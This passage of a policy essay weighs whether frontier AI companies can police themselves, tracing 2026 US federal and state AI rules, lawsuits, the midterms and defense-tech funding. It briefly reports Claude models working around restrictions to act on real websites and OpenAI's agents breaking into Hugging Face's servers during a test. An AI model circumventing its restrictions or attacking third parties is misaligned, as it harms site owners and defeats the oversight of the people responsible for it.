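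OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Some readers responded more harshly. The Chinese technology publication 爱范儿, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), reported one proposal that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much of its stock they hold and have sold. Having money doesn't make Robinson's account of the company wrong, though it may explain why he could afford to leave. A fairer reservation is that he is one person, and that colleagues who thought the company was careful enough had no reason to resign and write about it.

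He was not the first to say it, though. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Two people with senior safety jobs made much the same complaint more than two years apart, which is some evidence against self-checking at OpenAI. It doesn't contradict the claim that companies understand their systems, because both men had learned about the dangers by working there. They doubted whether the company would act on what its staff knew.

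The three researchers OpenAI fired are a harder case, because the two sides disagree about what happened. The firing of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni was public by the start of October, when CBS News published *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three gave their side about a week later in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups.

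They accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. According to Chan, Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

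OpenAI answered on October 9 that the three had committed a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Huo (2026) described the same disagreement for NPR in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company did not say publicly what the sensitive information was. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought this mattered a great deal. He wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic and possibly damaging step, though he did not believe that safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked.

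Until somebody answers Achiam's question, outsiders have no good way to tell who is right. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a confidentiality policy as many employers would, and the episode has little to do with safety. If the researchers are right, the company punished people for doing work that outside evaluation depends on. Either way, the case supports outside checking, because OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. Evaluators such as METR learn much of what they know by talking to employees, and the dismissals gave OpenAI staff who heard about them a new reason to say less, whether or not the company intended that. If evaluators had a legal right to see the evidence, they would depend less on employees having the courage to talk.

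### Anthropic's disclosures and METR's review

Anthropic has a stronger reputation for caution than OpenAI, so its record is a fairer test of self-checking at its best. In early October the company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

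The disclosure counts for self-checking because Anthropic investigated its own systems, published results that embarrassed it, and gave up a useful kind of testing. But the company's safeguards had not kept Claude from acting on other people's websites, which counts against self-checking. The case also supports outside checking, because Anthropic itself judged the impact to be minimal, and the owners of the sites had good reason to want a second opinion.

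In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of its AI and found that the report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behavior.

The understatement may have been an honest mistake, as the pace of progress is hard to measure and METR was writing some months later. But Anthropic had all the data on the subject, and an interest in seeming to have the risks under control.

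This case supports outside checking more clearly than any of the others. Anthropic understood its systems better than METR did in nearly every way, but METR still corrected it on something important. To be useful, an outsider needs enough access to check a particular claim and no stake in the result, but it doesn't need to know more than the company.

Access is also the weak point, because METR has no legal power to inspect a company and depends on what Anthropic agrees to show it. Some of that information has to stay secret, since every competitor would want a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. A public agency with confidential access would have to keep the same secrets, but Anthropic could not end the agency's access.

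### Customers, investors and courts

Companies that sell dangerous products can lose customers, see their shares fall and face lawsuits. If those penalties are large enough, a company has good reason to be careful without a regulator telling it how. The economist Steven Shavell described when this works in his 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability, meaning having to pay for harm after it happens, works well when companies know more about a risk than regulators do. It also saves the cost of supervising those who never cause an accident. But liability works badly when a company could not afford to pay for all the damage or could escape a lawsuit because nobody traces the harm to it.

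Suppose another month of testing would cost an AI company $50 million and halve the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The testing would prevent $100 million of damage on average, so it would be worth doing. But a company with only $20 billion to lose would save itself just $20 million on average, so it would skip the testing if it cared only about money. If victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, the company's average saving would fall to $10 million.

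A very large company such as Google might be able to pay the full damages, so liability gives it a stronger reason to test. For a startup with $20 million in the bank, the expected saving from testing would be $20,000. The argument from liability is therefore hard to combine with the argument about small companies, because the companies most burdened by regulation are also the ones that lawsuits are least able to restrain. Insurance could help if the law required startups to carry it, but that requirement would itself be a regulation.

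California's case against OpenAI is the most important test so far of whether the courts will act. The state sued in November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court had not reached a judgment by early December, so the case is not yet evidence that OpenAI was negligent or that a court will punish it.

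The lawsuit helps the argument for self-policing because it suggests that existing law can reach an AI company without a new statute. It also helps the critics, since an elected government had to bring the case and a court will have to enforce any penalty. The lawsuit may well make OpenAI more careful about its next model, but as an outside check after the fact, it could not have prevented the break-in. Anyone who trusts the courts to police AI companies also has to want strong liability law, which was first on Pascal's list.

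Customers have less power than courts to hold AI companies to account for harm to third parties. They can punish a company for a product that fails them, but Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander. A business happy with its AI agents may not care much, or even know, that the developer's other agents broke into someone else's servers during a test. Some customers do care, particularly large ones that worry about their own networks, and a reputation for safety is worth money to a lab that sells to banks.

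Investors had not visibly punished the industry either. Burke notes that the technology sector continued to drive economic growth even as companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks throughout the year. A sector can grow while one company in it has a bad year, so this does not prove that investors ignored safety. Investors also need information before they can react, and much of it comes from disclosure rules. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, for example, which warned of catastrophic risks, is a document that securities law requires of a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors' ability to discipline a lab therefore depends partly on existing hard law.

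### A divided industry

The claim that AI companies can be left to check themselves is less convincing because their leaders have not made it consistently. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, accused the companies of gambling with people's lives and called for a pause. Amodei then set out a plan for developing AI more carefully. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) connects both events to Robinson's resignation a few weeks later. Altman also called for slower development. By September 15, the industry's increasingly urgent warnings had met political resistance in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

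Burke reports that some critics suspected Amodei and Altman of issuing the warnings to win favor with investors before their companies went public, and before midterm elections in which voters angry about data centers might change the balance of power. The timing fits that suspicion, since a company about to go public would like to seem responsible, and one that expected Democrats to do well in November had reason to sound open to regulation.

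But the calls also make sense if the two men meant them. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals that don't, so its chief executive could sincerely want everyone to go slower and still refuse to go first. A common rule could solve that problem, but self-policing cannot, because each company controls only its own pace. The two men would have given much the same speeches in September whether they were sincere or cynical, so a better test is what the companies do when Congress considers a specific bill that would bind them.

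Other executives took mixed positions. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, was at the White House on September 29. He told CNBC that technology leaders share responsibility for AI's known dangers and that the public would not accept one set of rules for their industry and another for everyone else. Palantir is in the same part of the industry as the people Burke heard at Tech Week, but Karp was plainly less relaxed than they were about the public's patience. Amodei signed the accord on September 29 and told reporters that the technology had "very real risks". He said that how to address them was "still under discussion".

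## Whether the United States had moved further from governing AI

In the AP story that ABC News carried from Tech Week, Burke wrote that the nation was "further from governing AI systems than it was a few years ago." That claim is hard to test as it stands, because governing an industry takes several powers and a country can gain one while losing another. Five matter for frontier AI: the power to learn what companies are building, test it, set standards for it, stop a release, and punish harm.

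The answer also depends on the starting point. "A few years ago" most naturally means late 2023 and 2024, when Biden's executive order on AI was in force. The country would look closer to governing AI by almost every measure if compared with 2022, because the federal government had no rules written for frontier models then. Burke was writing about the nation, so the states count too, although all her reasons were federal.

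### What Biden's order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) printed it two days later. Under Section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. The companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from attack. They had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm, and explain what they had done in response.

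The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red-team results on four dangers: models helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and copying or spreading themselves. The second resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in 2026.

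Biden's order applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about eleven and a half days. No publicly known model had reached that threshold when Biden signed the order, so the requirement targeted the next generation of models.

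The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, noted that Biden drew his legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to secure the national defense. The act let him demand information without waiting for Congress. But section 4.2 only required reporting. A company whose model did badly in its tests had to tell the government, and could then release the model anyway.

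The requirement was also less settled than Burke's summary suggests. The Biden White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel reports from leading developers. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring the reports every quarter, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

The rest of the order's safety provisions mostly concerned standards and testing. The order directed NIST to write voluntary guidelines for developers, and the Department of Energy to build tools for testing whether models could contribute to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also directed officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Mandatory guidelines would have bound the businesses that use AI in those systems more than the labs that develop it.

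NIST also made voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements didn't cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results.

### The repeal and the order against state laws

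Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the reporting requirement lost its basis. Three days later he signed another order telling agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, describes his early actions as mostly focused on reducing regulation.

Even in July 2025, though, President Trump set one kind of standard when he ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that followed "unbiased AI principles", including truth-seeking. Companies that did not sell to the government could ignore the principles, but most frontier labs wanted to sell to it.

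The order that Burke cited against state regulation came on December 11, 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained of "50 discordant" state standards and called for a single "minimally burdensome" national one. Until Congress passed it, he wanted his administration to check the most "onerous" state laws, and he gave several agencies work to do:

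- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of onerous laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrode state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

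None of this could repeal a state law. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, normally requires an act of Congress or an agency regulation that Congress has authorized. A president can send lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but a judge has to agree with them. He can attach conditions to grants only as far as the statutes funding them allow. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, warned in the same month that the effort would face legal hurdles and that its full effect was uncertain. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, which would have been unnecessary if the order could override state laws by itself.

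The results by the summer were modest. Colorado's law against discrimination by algorithms was the only state law that the order named. Musk's xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) announced on April 24 that it was joining the case. The Commerce Department's list had been due on March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The FTC's statement was due then too, but the commission was still taking public comments on a draft in July, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The firm also described the Colorado law as "since-revised".

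In June, the AP reporter Marc Levy wrote in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law. This is slightly misleading, because it is true only if joining a company's lawsuit doesn't count. More importantly, he found that Trump's December order hadn't seemed to discourage the states, which had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. The order is good evidence that Trump wanted the states to govern AI less, but weak evidence that they did.

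### From an abandoned order to a voluntary one

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) credits the announcement with prompting the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures.

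Trump was first due to sign an order on May 21 at an Oval Office event with technology executives, but he canceled the signing because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with an advanced model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

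Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose which partners, such as banks or utilities, should have it early to strengthen their defenses.

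Everything the developer does in that process is voluntary. Section 3(c) also rules out reading the order as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also saw a continuing shift from the broader safety concerns of Biden's order toward security.

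Cybersecurity Dive called the June order a "striking about-face", which fairly describes Trump's attitude. The order is a mixed replacement for the Biden order he had repealed. Biden could require a company to report on its tests, but the government didn't get access to the model. Trump's order lets government experts examine the model itself, which should tell them more than a company's summary, but only if the company agrees. It also covers a narrower range of risks, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen might never count as a covered frontier model.

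### The June restrictions

Within two weeks the administration had gone well beyond its own voluntary process. On June 12 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that officials then pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, Sol, to about 20 government-approved partners. No American company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

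Export controls formally restrict what goes to foreigners, but a company can't easily keep an online service open to the American public while blocking every foreign user. The Congressional Research Service describes the outcome as the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model. Biden's administration had written export rules for AI chips and model weights, but it never tried to block a model's release in the United States.

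Against this background, executives complained that improvised oversight was worse than anything Biden had proposed. One senior executive called it "a de facto European-style licensing regime." Paul Lekas, of a trade association whose members include leading AI companies, wanted a formal process in place of "a one-off license". An adviser to several frontier labs described companies as "walking on eggshells" because they feared that pushing the White House for clarity would bring more restrictions. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under Biden, blamed the administration's earlier dismissiveness. He thought it had hired no experts and done no preparation, so its decisions were "almost vibes-based". Dean Ball, a former Trump official who was about to join OpenAI, considered the administration's concerns entirely legitimate but its response probably an overreaction.

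Most of these people had an interest in the outcome, and some exaggerated. Khan spoke of an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but on June 26 the government let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, and by November Anthropic had a successor to Fable 5 on the market. OpenAI, not the government, halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Still, no one disputes that the administration restricted two Anthropic models and pushed OpenAI to limit a third.

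"Hands-off" fits the accord and the administration's refusal to write general rules for frontier labs, but it describes the whole federal record poorly. The administration also restricted particular models, set conditions on the ones it bought and went to court against a state.

A government that can keep a model off the market has real power over the company that made it, so it would be odd to say the United States was not governing AI, though it was governing badly. A defender of Burke's claim could answer that governing means applying known rules, and that a president who blocks a model one month and frees it the next is merely intervening. This objection has considerable merit, because companies cannot plan around unwritten rules and the public can't tell whether officials are protecting it or settling scores. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported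 that in September a nonprofit ethics group sued the administration for information about what the group called a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

### State laws and lawsuits

The strongest evidence against Burke's claim comes from the states. At the end of 2024, no state had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a strict bill that September. He signed a milder replacement, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the accord. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

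Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. A company that breaks the law, including by failing to follow its own plan, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

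California's law goes beyond self-policing in that the state can punish a company for breaking the rules the company wrote for itself. But the law gives the state no power to approve or stop a release. Its definition of a critical incident centers on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers, so a company might not have to report a break-in that only exposed another company's data.

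New York passed a similar law in 2025, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it was not yet in force when Burke wrote. Illinois legislators went further in the spring of 2026, passing a bill by a nearly unanimous vote. Levy reported that the bill, then awaiting the governor's decision, would require developers to have an independent auditor review whether they follow their own policies. Such review is one of the accord's four layers, and the legislators passed the bill months before the accord existed.

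States can also sue under older laws, as California did against OpenAI in November. That case came after Burke's story, so it isn't evidence that she was wrong in October. But the general laws that let states sue companies were in place in both 2023 and 2026.

### The bills in Congress

Congress passed no law governing frontier models in either period. Steven Sloan and Mary Clare Jalonick reported in a September AP story, carried by ABC News, that Trump had dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy" and that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, was largely deferring to the White House. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to do, including passing a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

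In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). It would require frontier developers to disclose more about their models and report critical safety incidents. It also covers whistleblower protections and independent organizations that verify safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (quoted in ArcaMax).

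By October the pair's FRONTIER Act was one of the main bills under discussion. Hashim and Irwin reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had partly endorsed it, but that many Democrats considered it a nonstarter because it too would preempt state laws. Democratic leaders were also annoyed that Trahan had bypassed them.

Other Democrats offered alternatives. Maria Cantwell, the party's senior member on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework calling for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts, which would strengthen the powers to learn and to test. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs previewed a bill for a federal agency to set standards, with an "emergency switch" that would let the government shut down models. Trahan published a separate bill on liability, which concerns the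 power to punish. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence, using the term as researchers do rather than as Trump does.

The parties disagreed less about these powers than one might expect. Guthrie said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", which is close to what Beyer and Jacobs wanted. The future of state laws was the harder question.

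### Why preemption divides the parties

Congress can write a federal standard as a floor, which leaves states free to demand more, or as a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Most Republicans who want a national AI law want a ceiling. They argue that a model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of rules multiply legal costs and let the strictest large state set policy for everyone. Startups suffer most from this, for the fixed-cost reasons Andreessen and Horowitz give. In March the White House had urged Congress to preempt state laws broadly and take a "light-touch" approach to federal regulation, as Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) summarized it.

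Most Democrats objected to that combination because state laws were the only binding safety rules written for frontier labs, and a light federal law that replaced them could leave the country with weaker rules than it already had. A three-year freeze is also long when, as Robinson told Burke, companies release new generations of models weeks apart. Beyer and Jacobs disliked the FRONTIER Act because of preemption, and Cantwell's framework did not discuss it. Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of AI regulation, replied that no national framework would be possible until Cantwell was "willing to get serious about preemption".

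The main question is how strong the federal law would be. A Democrat might accept a federal law that barred stricter state rules if it were at least as strong as California's, and a Republican who cared mainly about uniformity might not mind a strict rule if it were the only one. Trahan's work with Obernolte suggests that some members could agree to that compromise. The split isn't purely partisan, since members of both parties criticized Trump's move against the states.

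### The midterms and public opinion

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to the AP count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027.

The midterm result damaged the plan to override state laws more than anything the courts had done. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) said it had upended Republican hopes of preempting state AI and privacy laws. Democrats will chair the committees, and *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) predicted a major change in congressional oversight. A committee with subpoena power can demand documents from a frontier lab or from the officials who restricted models in June, so Congress could, without passing a bill,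 recover some of its power to learn what companies are building.

New legislation will be harder. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. On the morning after the vote, he estimated that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. That would still leave them four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate. Trump also keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

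By early December, the election had changed attitudes toward regulating AI more than it had changed the rules. Charles Mok, a technology policy writer, heard Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force speak at a conference in San Francisco on December 1. In *The Tech Bros and the Pols*, Mok (2026) found Kupor conciliatory about having some safeguards, though Kupor still stressed innovation. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard was now possible.

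Hashim noted that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters did pass more than 30 measures to restrict data centers, and Goldman Sachs warned investors the next morning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data center capacity. Burke had mentioned in October that many voters opposed data centers. Someone can vote against a data center because of its demand for electricity and have no opinion on frontier models, so the measures are weak evidence of support for any of the five powers. They show that many voters were less happy about the industry's growth than the investors celebrating at Tech Week.

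### A verdict on each power

| Power | Late 2023 and 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what companies are building | Federal reports required for the largest models | No general federal requirement; California requires published safety plans and incident reports |
| Test it | Voluntary federal access, by agreement with two companies | Voluntary federal access for up to 30 days, focused on cyberattacks |
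| Set standards | Federal guidelines that developers could ignore | Companies set their own; California can penalize those that break them |
| Stop a release | No federal attempt to block one at home | Federal restrictions on particular models, without a settled procedure |
| Punish harm | General criminal, consumer and liability law | The same, plus penalties under California's law |

Burke is right about the government's power to learn what AI companies are doing. In 2024 the federal government could require reports on training and safety tests, but it had given up that power by October 2026. California recovered part of it with a law that covers the main frontier labs, but companies mostly report to the state after something has gone wrong or when a model is ready for release. The country lost the earlier warning it had under Biden's order, which covered training that was still under way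 or only planned.

The government's legal power to test had changed little, because testing required the company's consent in both periods. In practice, its ability to test for hacking risks had probably grown, because the NSA brings expertise that NIST does not have. Its ability to test for biological and chemical risks may have grown or shrunk, depending on how much testing NIST and the Department of Energy kept doing without Biden's order.

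Federal standard-setting had retreated from guidelines written by a public agency to standards that six companies will write for themselves. The retreat was smaller than it looks, because developers had been free to ignore the guidelines. Burke's claim is wrong about this power for the country as a whole, because by 2026 a frontier lab could be penalized for breaking its own safety plan, which was not possible in 2024.

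Her claim is close to the opposite of the truth when it comes to stopping a release. The Trump administration stopped one in June, which Biden's had never tried to do. But it had no law specifying when the government may do this, what evidence it needs and how a company can appeal. Without one, the use of this power depends on the President's attention, and a dangerous model could be released while he is focused on something else.

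Governments had gained slightly more power to punish, almost entirely at the state level. Trump's June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking statute requires intent, which would be hard to prove against a company whose AI agents broke in on their own. California's penalties do not depend on that kind of intent, but they are small. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which the law's heaviest duties begin, and generally a far smaller share for the companies that signed the accord.

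## The defense-technology investment boom

The panel Burke attended on October 7 was about making money from defense. AP quotes Kyle Stanford of PitchBook, who opened by saying that the government was "for the first time" allocating $1 trillion to defense, including $13.5 billion for "autonomous systems and AI". He said this had brought more capital than ever into defense technology, meaning the drones, autonomous systems and military software that young companies sell to armed forces.

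### The $1 trillion and the $13.5 billion

Both figures are close to what the Pentagon requested for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, a week before Stanford spoke. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (June 2025) lists a request of $1,011.9 billion for national defense, including $961.6 billion for the department itself. Most of the rest was for nuclear weapons work and other agencies. The request for autonomous and remotely operated systems was $13.4 billion, so Stanford's figure for them was off by at most $100 million.

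The request for the regular annual budget was $892.6 billion, the same as the year before. The total reached a trillion only by including $119.3 billion from an unusual source, reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget laws with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Congress passed such a law in July 2025 but gave the Pentagon several years to spend the money, so the total for 2026 depends partly on how much of it is counted in that year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the next request, $1.5 trillion, at 42% above the 2026 budget. That implies a 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion, which supports Stanford's round number.

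According to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, the Pentagon's request was the first to list autonomy as a separate category. Of the $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems, which add up to about $12 billion. Some of the vehicles are remotely piloted drones, so calling the whole sum "autonomous systems and AI" is slightly inaccurate.

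MeriTalk, a government-technology publication, called the category a separate budget line. But Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money scattered across hundreds of lines. Congress therefore never voted on the $13.4 billion as a single sum, and there is no simple enacted figure to compare with it.

Stanford's $13.5 billion is 1.35% of $1 trillion, or 1.32% using the exact figures in the request. The Pentagon asked for more than 14 times as much, $194.7 billion, to pay and support its military personnel. Nearly all of the trillion dollars cited at the opening of the talk was for things that the founders in the room did not sell.

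### The 2027 request and what Congress did with it

By October the Pentagon had asked for far more. Its request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, included $75 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, or 5% of the $1.5 trillion total. Bloomberg Government reported that $54.6 billion of this was for a little-known office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests systems with American commandos. The request would have increased the office's budget about 240-fold, from $225.9 million in 2026. Someone at the panel could have cited it to argue that Stanford was understating the opportunity.

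However, nearly all of the office's money was to come from another reconciliation law. House appropriators released a $1 trillion defense bill in June (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its own bill, *Defense, 2027*, gives a total of nearly $1.1 trillion, with $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. That includes an additional $3 billion for the working group, which is more than 13 times its 2026 budget but only about 5% of what the Pentagon wanted for it.

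The senators objected to the method as well as the amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that progress on drones, munitions and other priorities requires steady annual increases, and that "none will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone." A startup that builds a factory to fill one year's orders may have nothing to make there the next year.

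Congress had still not settled the 2027 budget in late November, nearly two months into the fiscal year. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said there was no time left for reconciliation and that the final total would probably be closer to $1 trillion. Reconciliation would let Republicans pass a bill without Democratic votes, but it will be even less likely after they lose control of both chambers in January. If Coons is right, Congress will never provide most of the $54.6 billion.

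| Amount | Fiscal year | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,011.9 billion | 2026 | Requested in June 2025 | All national defense, including $119.3 billion from reconciliation |
| $13.4 billion | 2026 | Requested in June 2025 | Autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| $1.5 trillion | 2027 | Requested in April 2026 | All national defense, including reconciliation |
| $75 billion | 2027 | Requested in April 2026 | Drones and systems to counter them |
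| $1.07 trillion | 2027 | Senate committee's bill | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| $6.2 billion | 2027 | Senate committee's bill | Drones and systems to counter them |

### From a budget line to a company

A budget request is only the President's proposal to Congress. Congress then passes an appropriation, which gives the Pentagon legal authority to spend. A Pentagon office chooses what to buy and signs a contract, which commits the money. The company gets paid as it does the work or delivers the goods, sometimes years after the request.

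Suppose the Pentagon requests $100 million for small drones, and Congress provides $80 million. The office in charge spends $10 million on testing and staff, gives a $50 million contract to a large established company, and gives a $20 million contract to a startup that will deliver over two years. The startup might receive $10 million in the first year, a tenth of the original request. It has to buy parts and pay its engineers out of that, so it could easily make a loss. (The numbers are invented, but every step in them is ordinary.)

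So little reaches startups largely because of established contractors. FitzGerald (2026) notes in *A Tale of Two Markets* that the Pentagon commits more than $450 billion a year to contracts, and that the five biggest contractors received 30% of it in 2024. The 100 leading national security startups listed by the Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, together won $4.3 billion in 2025, slightly less than 1% of $450 billion. Those startups had raised more than $118 billion from investors.

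Many startups begin by building a prototype under a flexible agreement that avoids most of the normal purchasing rules, but few of these agreements have led to large orders. FitzGerald cites government auditors who reviewed 450 prototype awards by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. Only 14% of the awards made between 2016 and 2023 had led to production, though the rate was 51% among prototypes that companies had finished. The higher figure is more relevant to founders who expect to finish. Both may be too low, because the Pentagon does not track prototypes that lead to ordinary contracts.

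### What investors put in

Venture investors have been far more generous than the Pentagon's contracting officers. PitchBook counted $27.2 billion of venture deals in defense technology in 2024 and a record $49.1 billion in 2025, according to Defense News' *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (2026). Fortune (2024) gives a PitchBook total of $108 billion for 2021 to 2023, an average of $36 billion a year. By these figures, 2024 was a weak year, so the 2025 increase looks larger than it would against the earlier average. PitchBook may also have changed what it counts between the two reports.

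The pace of investment rose again in 2026. *Defense tech investors thought the war in Iran could make them millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports PitchBook's count of $19.8 billion across 262 deals in the first quarter, a record. *The Buyer Changed* (Wandzilak, 2026) gives PitchBook's total for the first half as $35.4 billion. Wandzilak works for Alumni Ventures, which sells investments in startups, and his article invites readers to invest in defense, so his advice calls for more caution than his figures.

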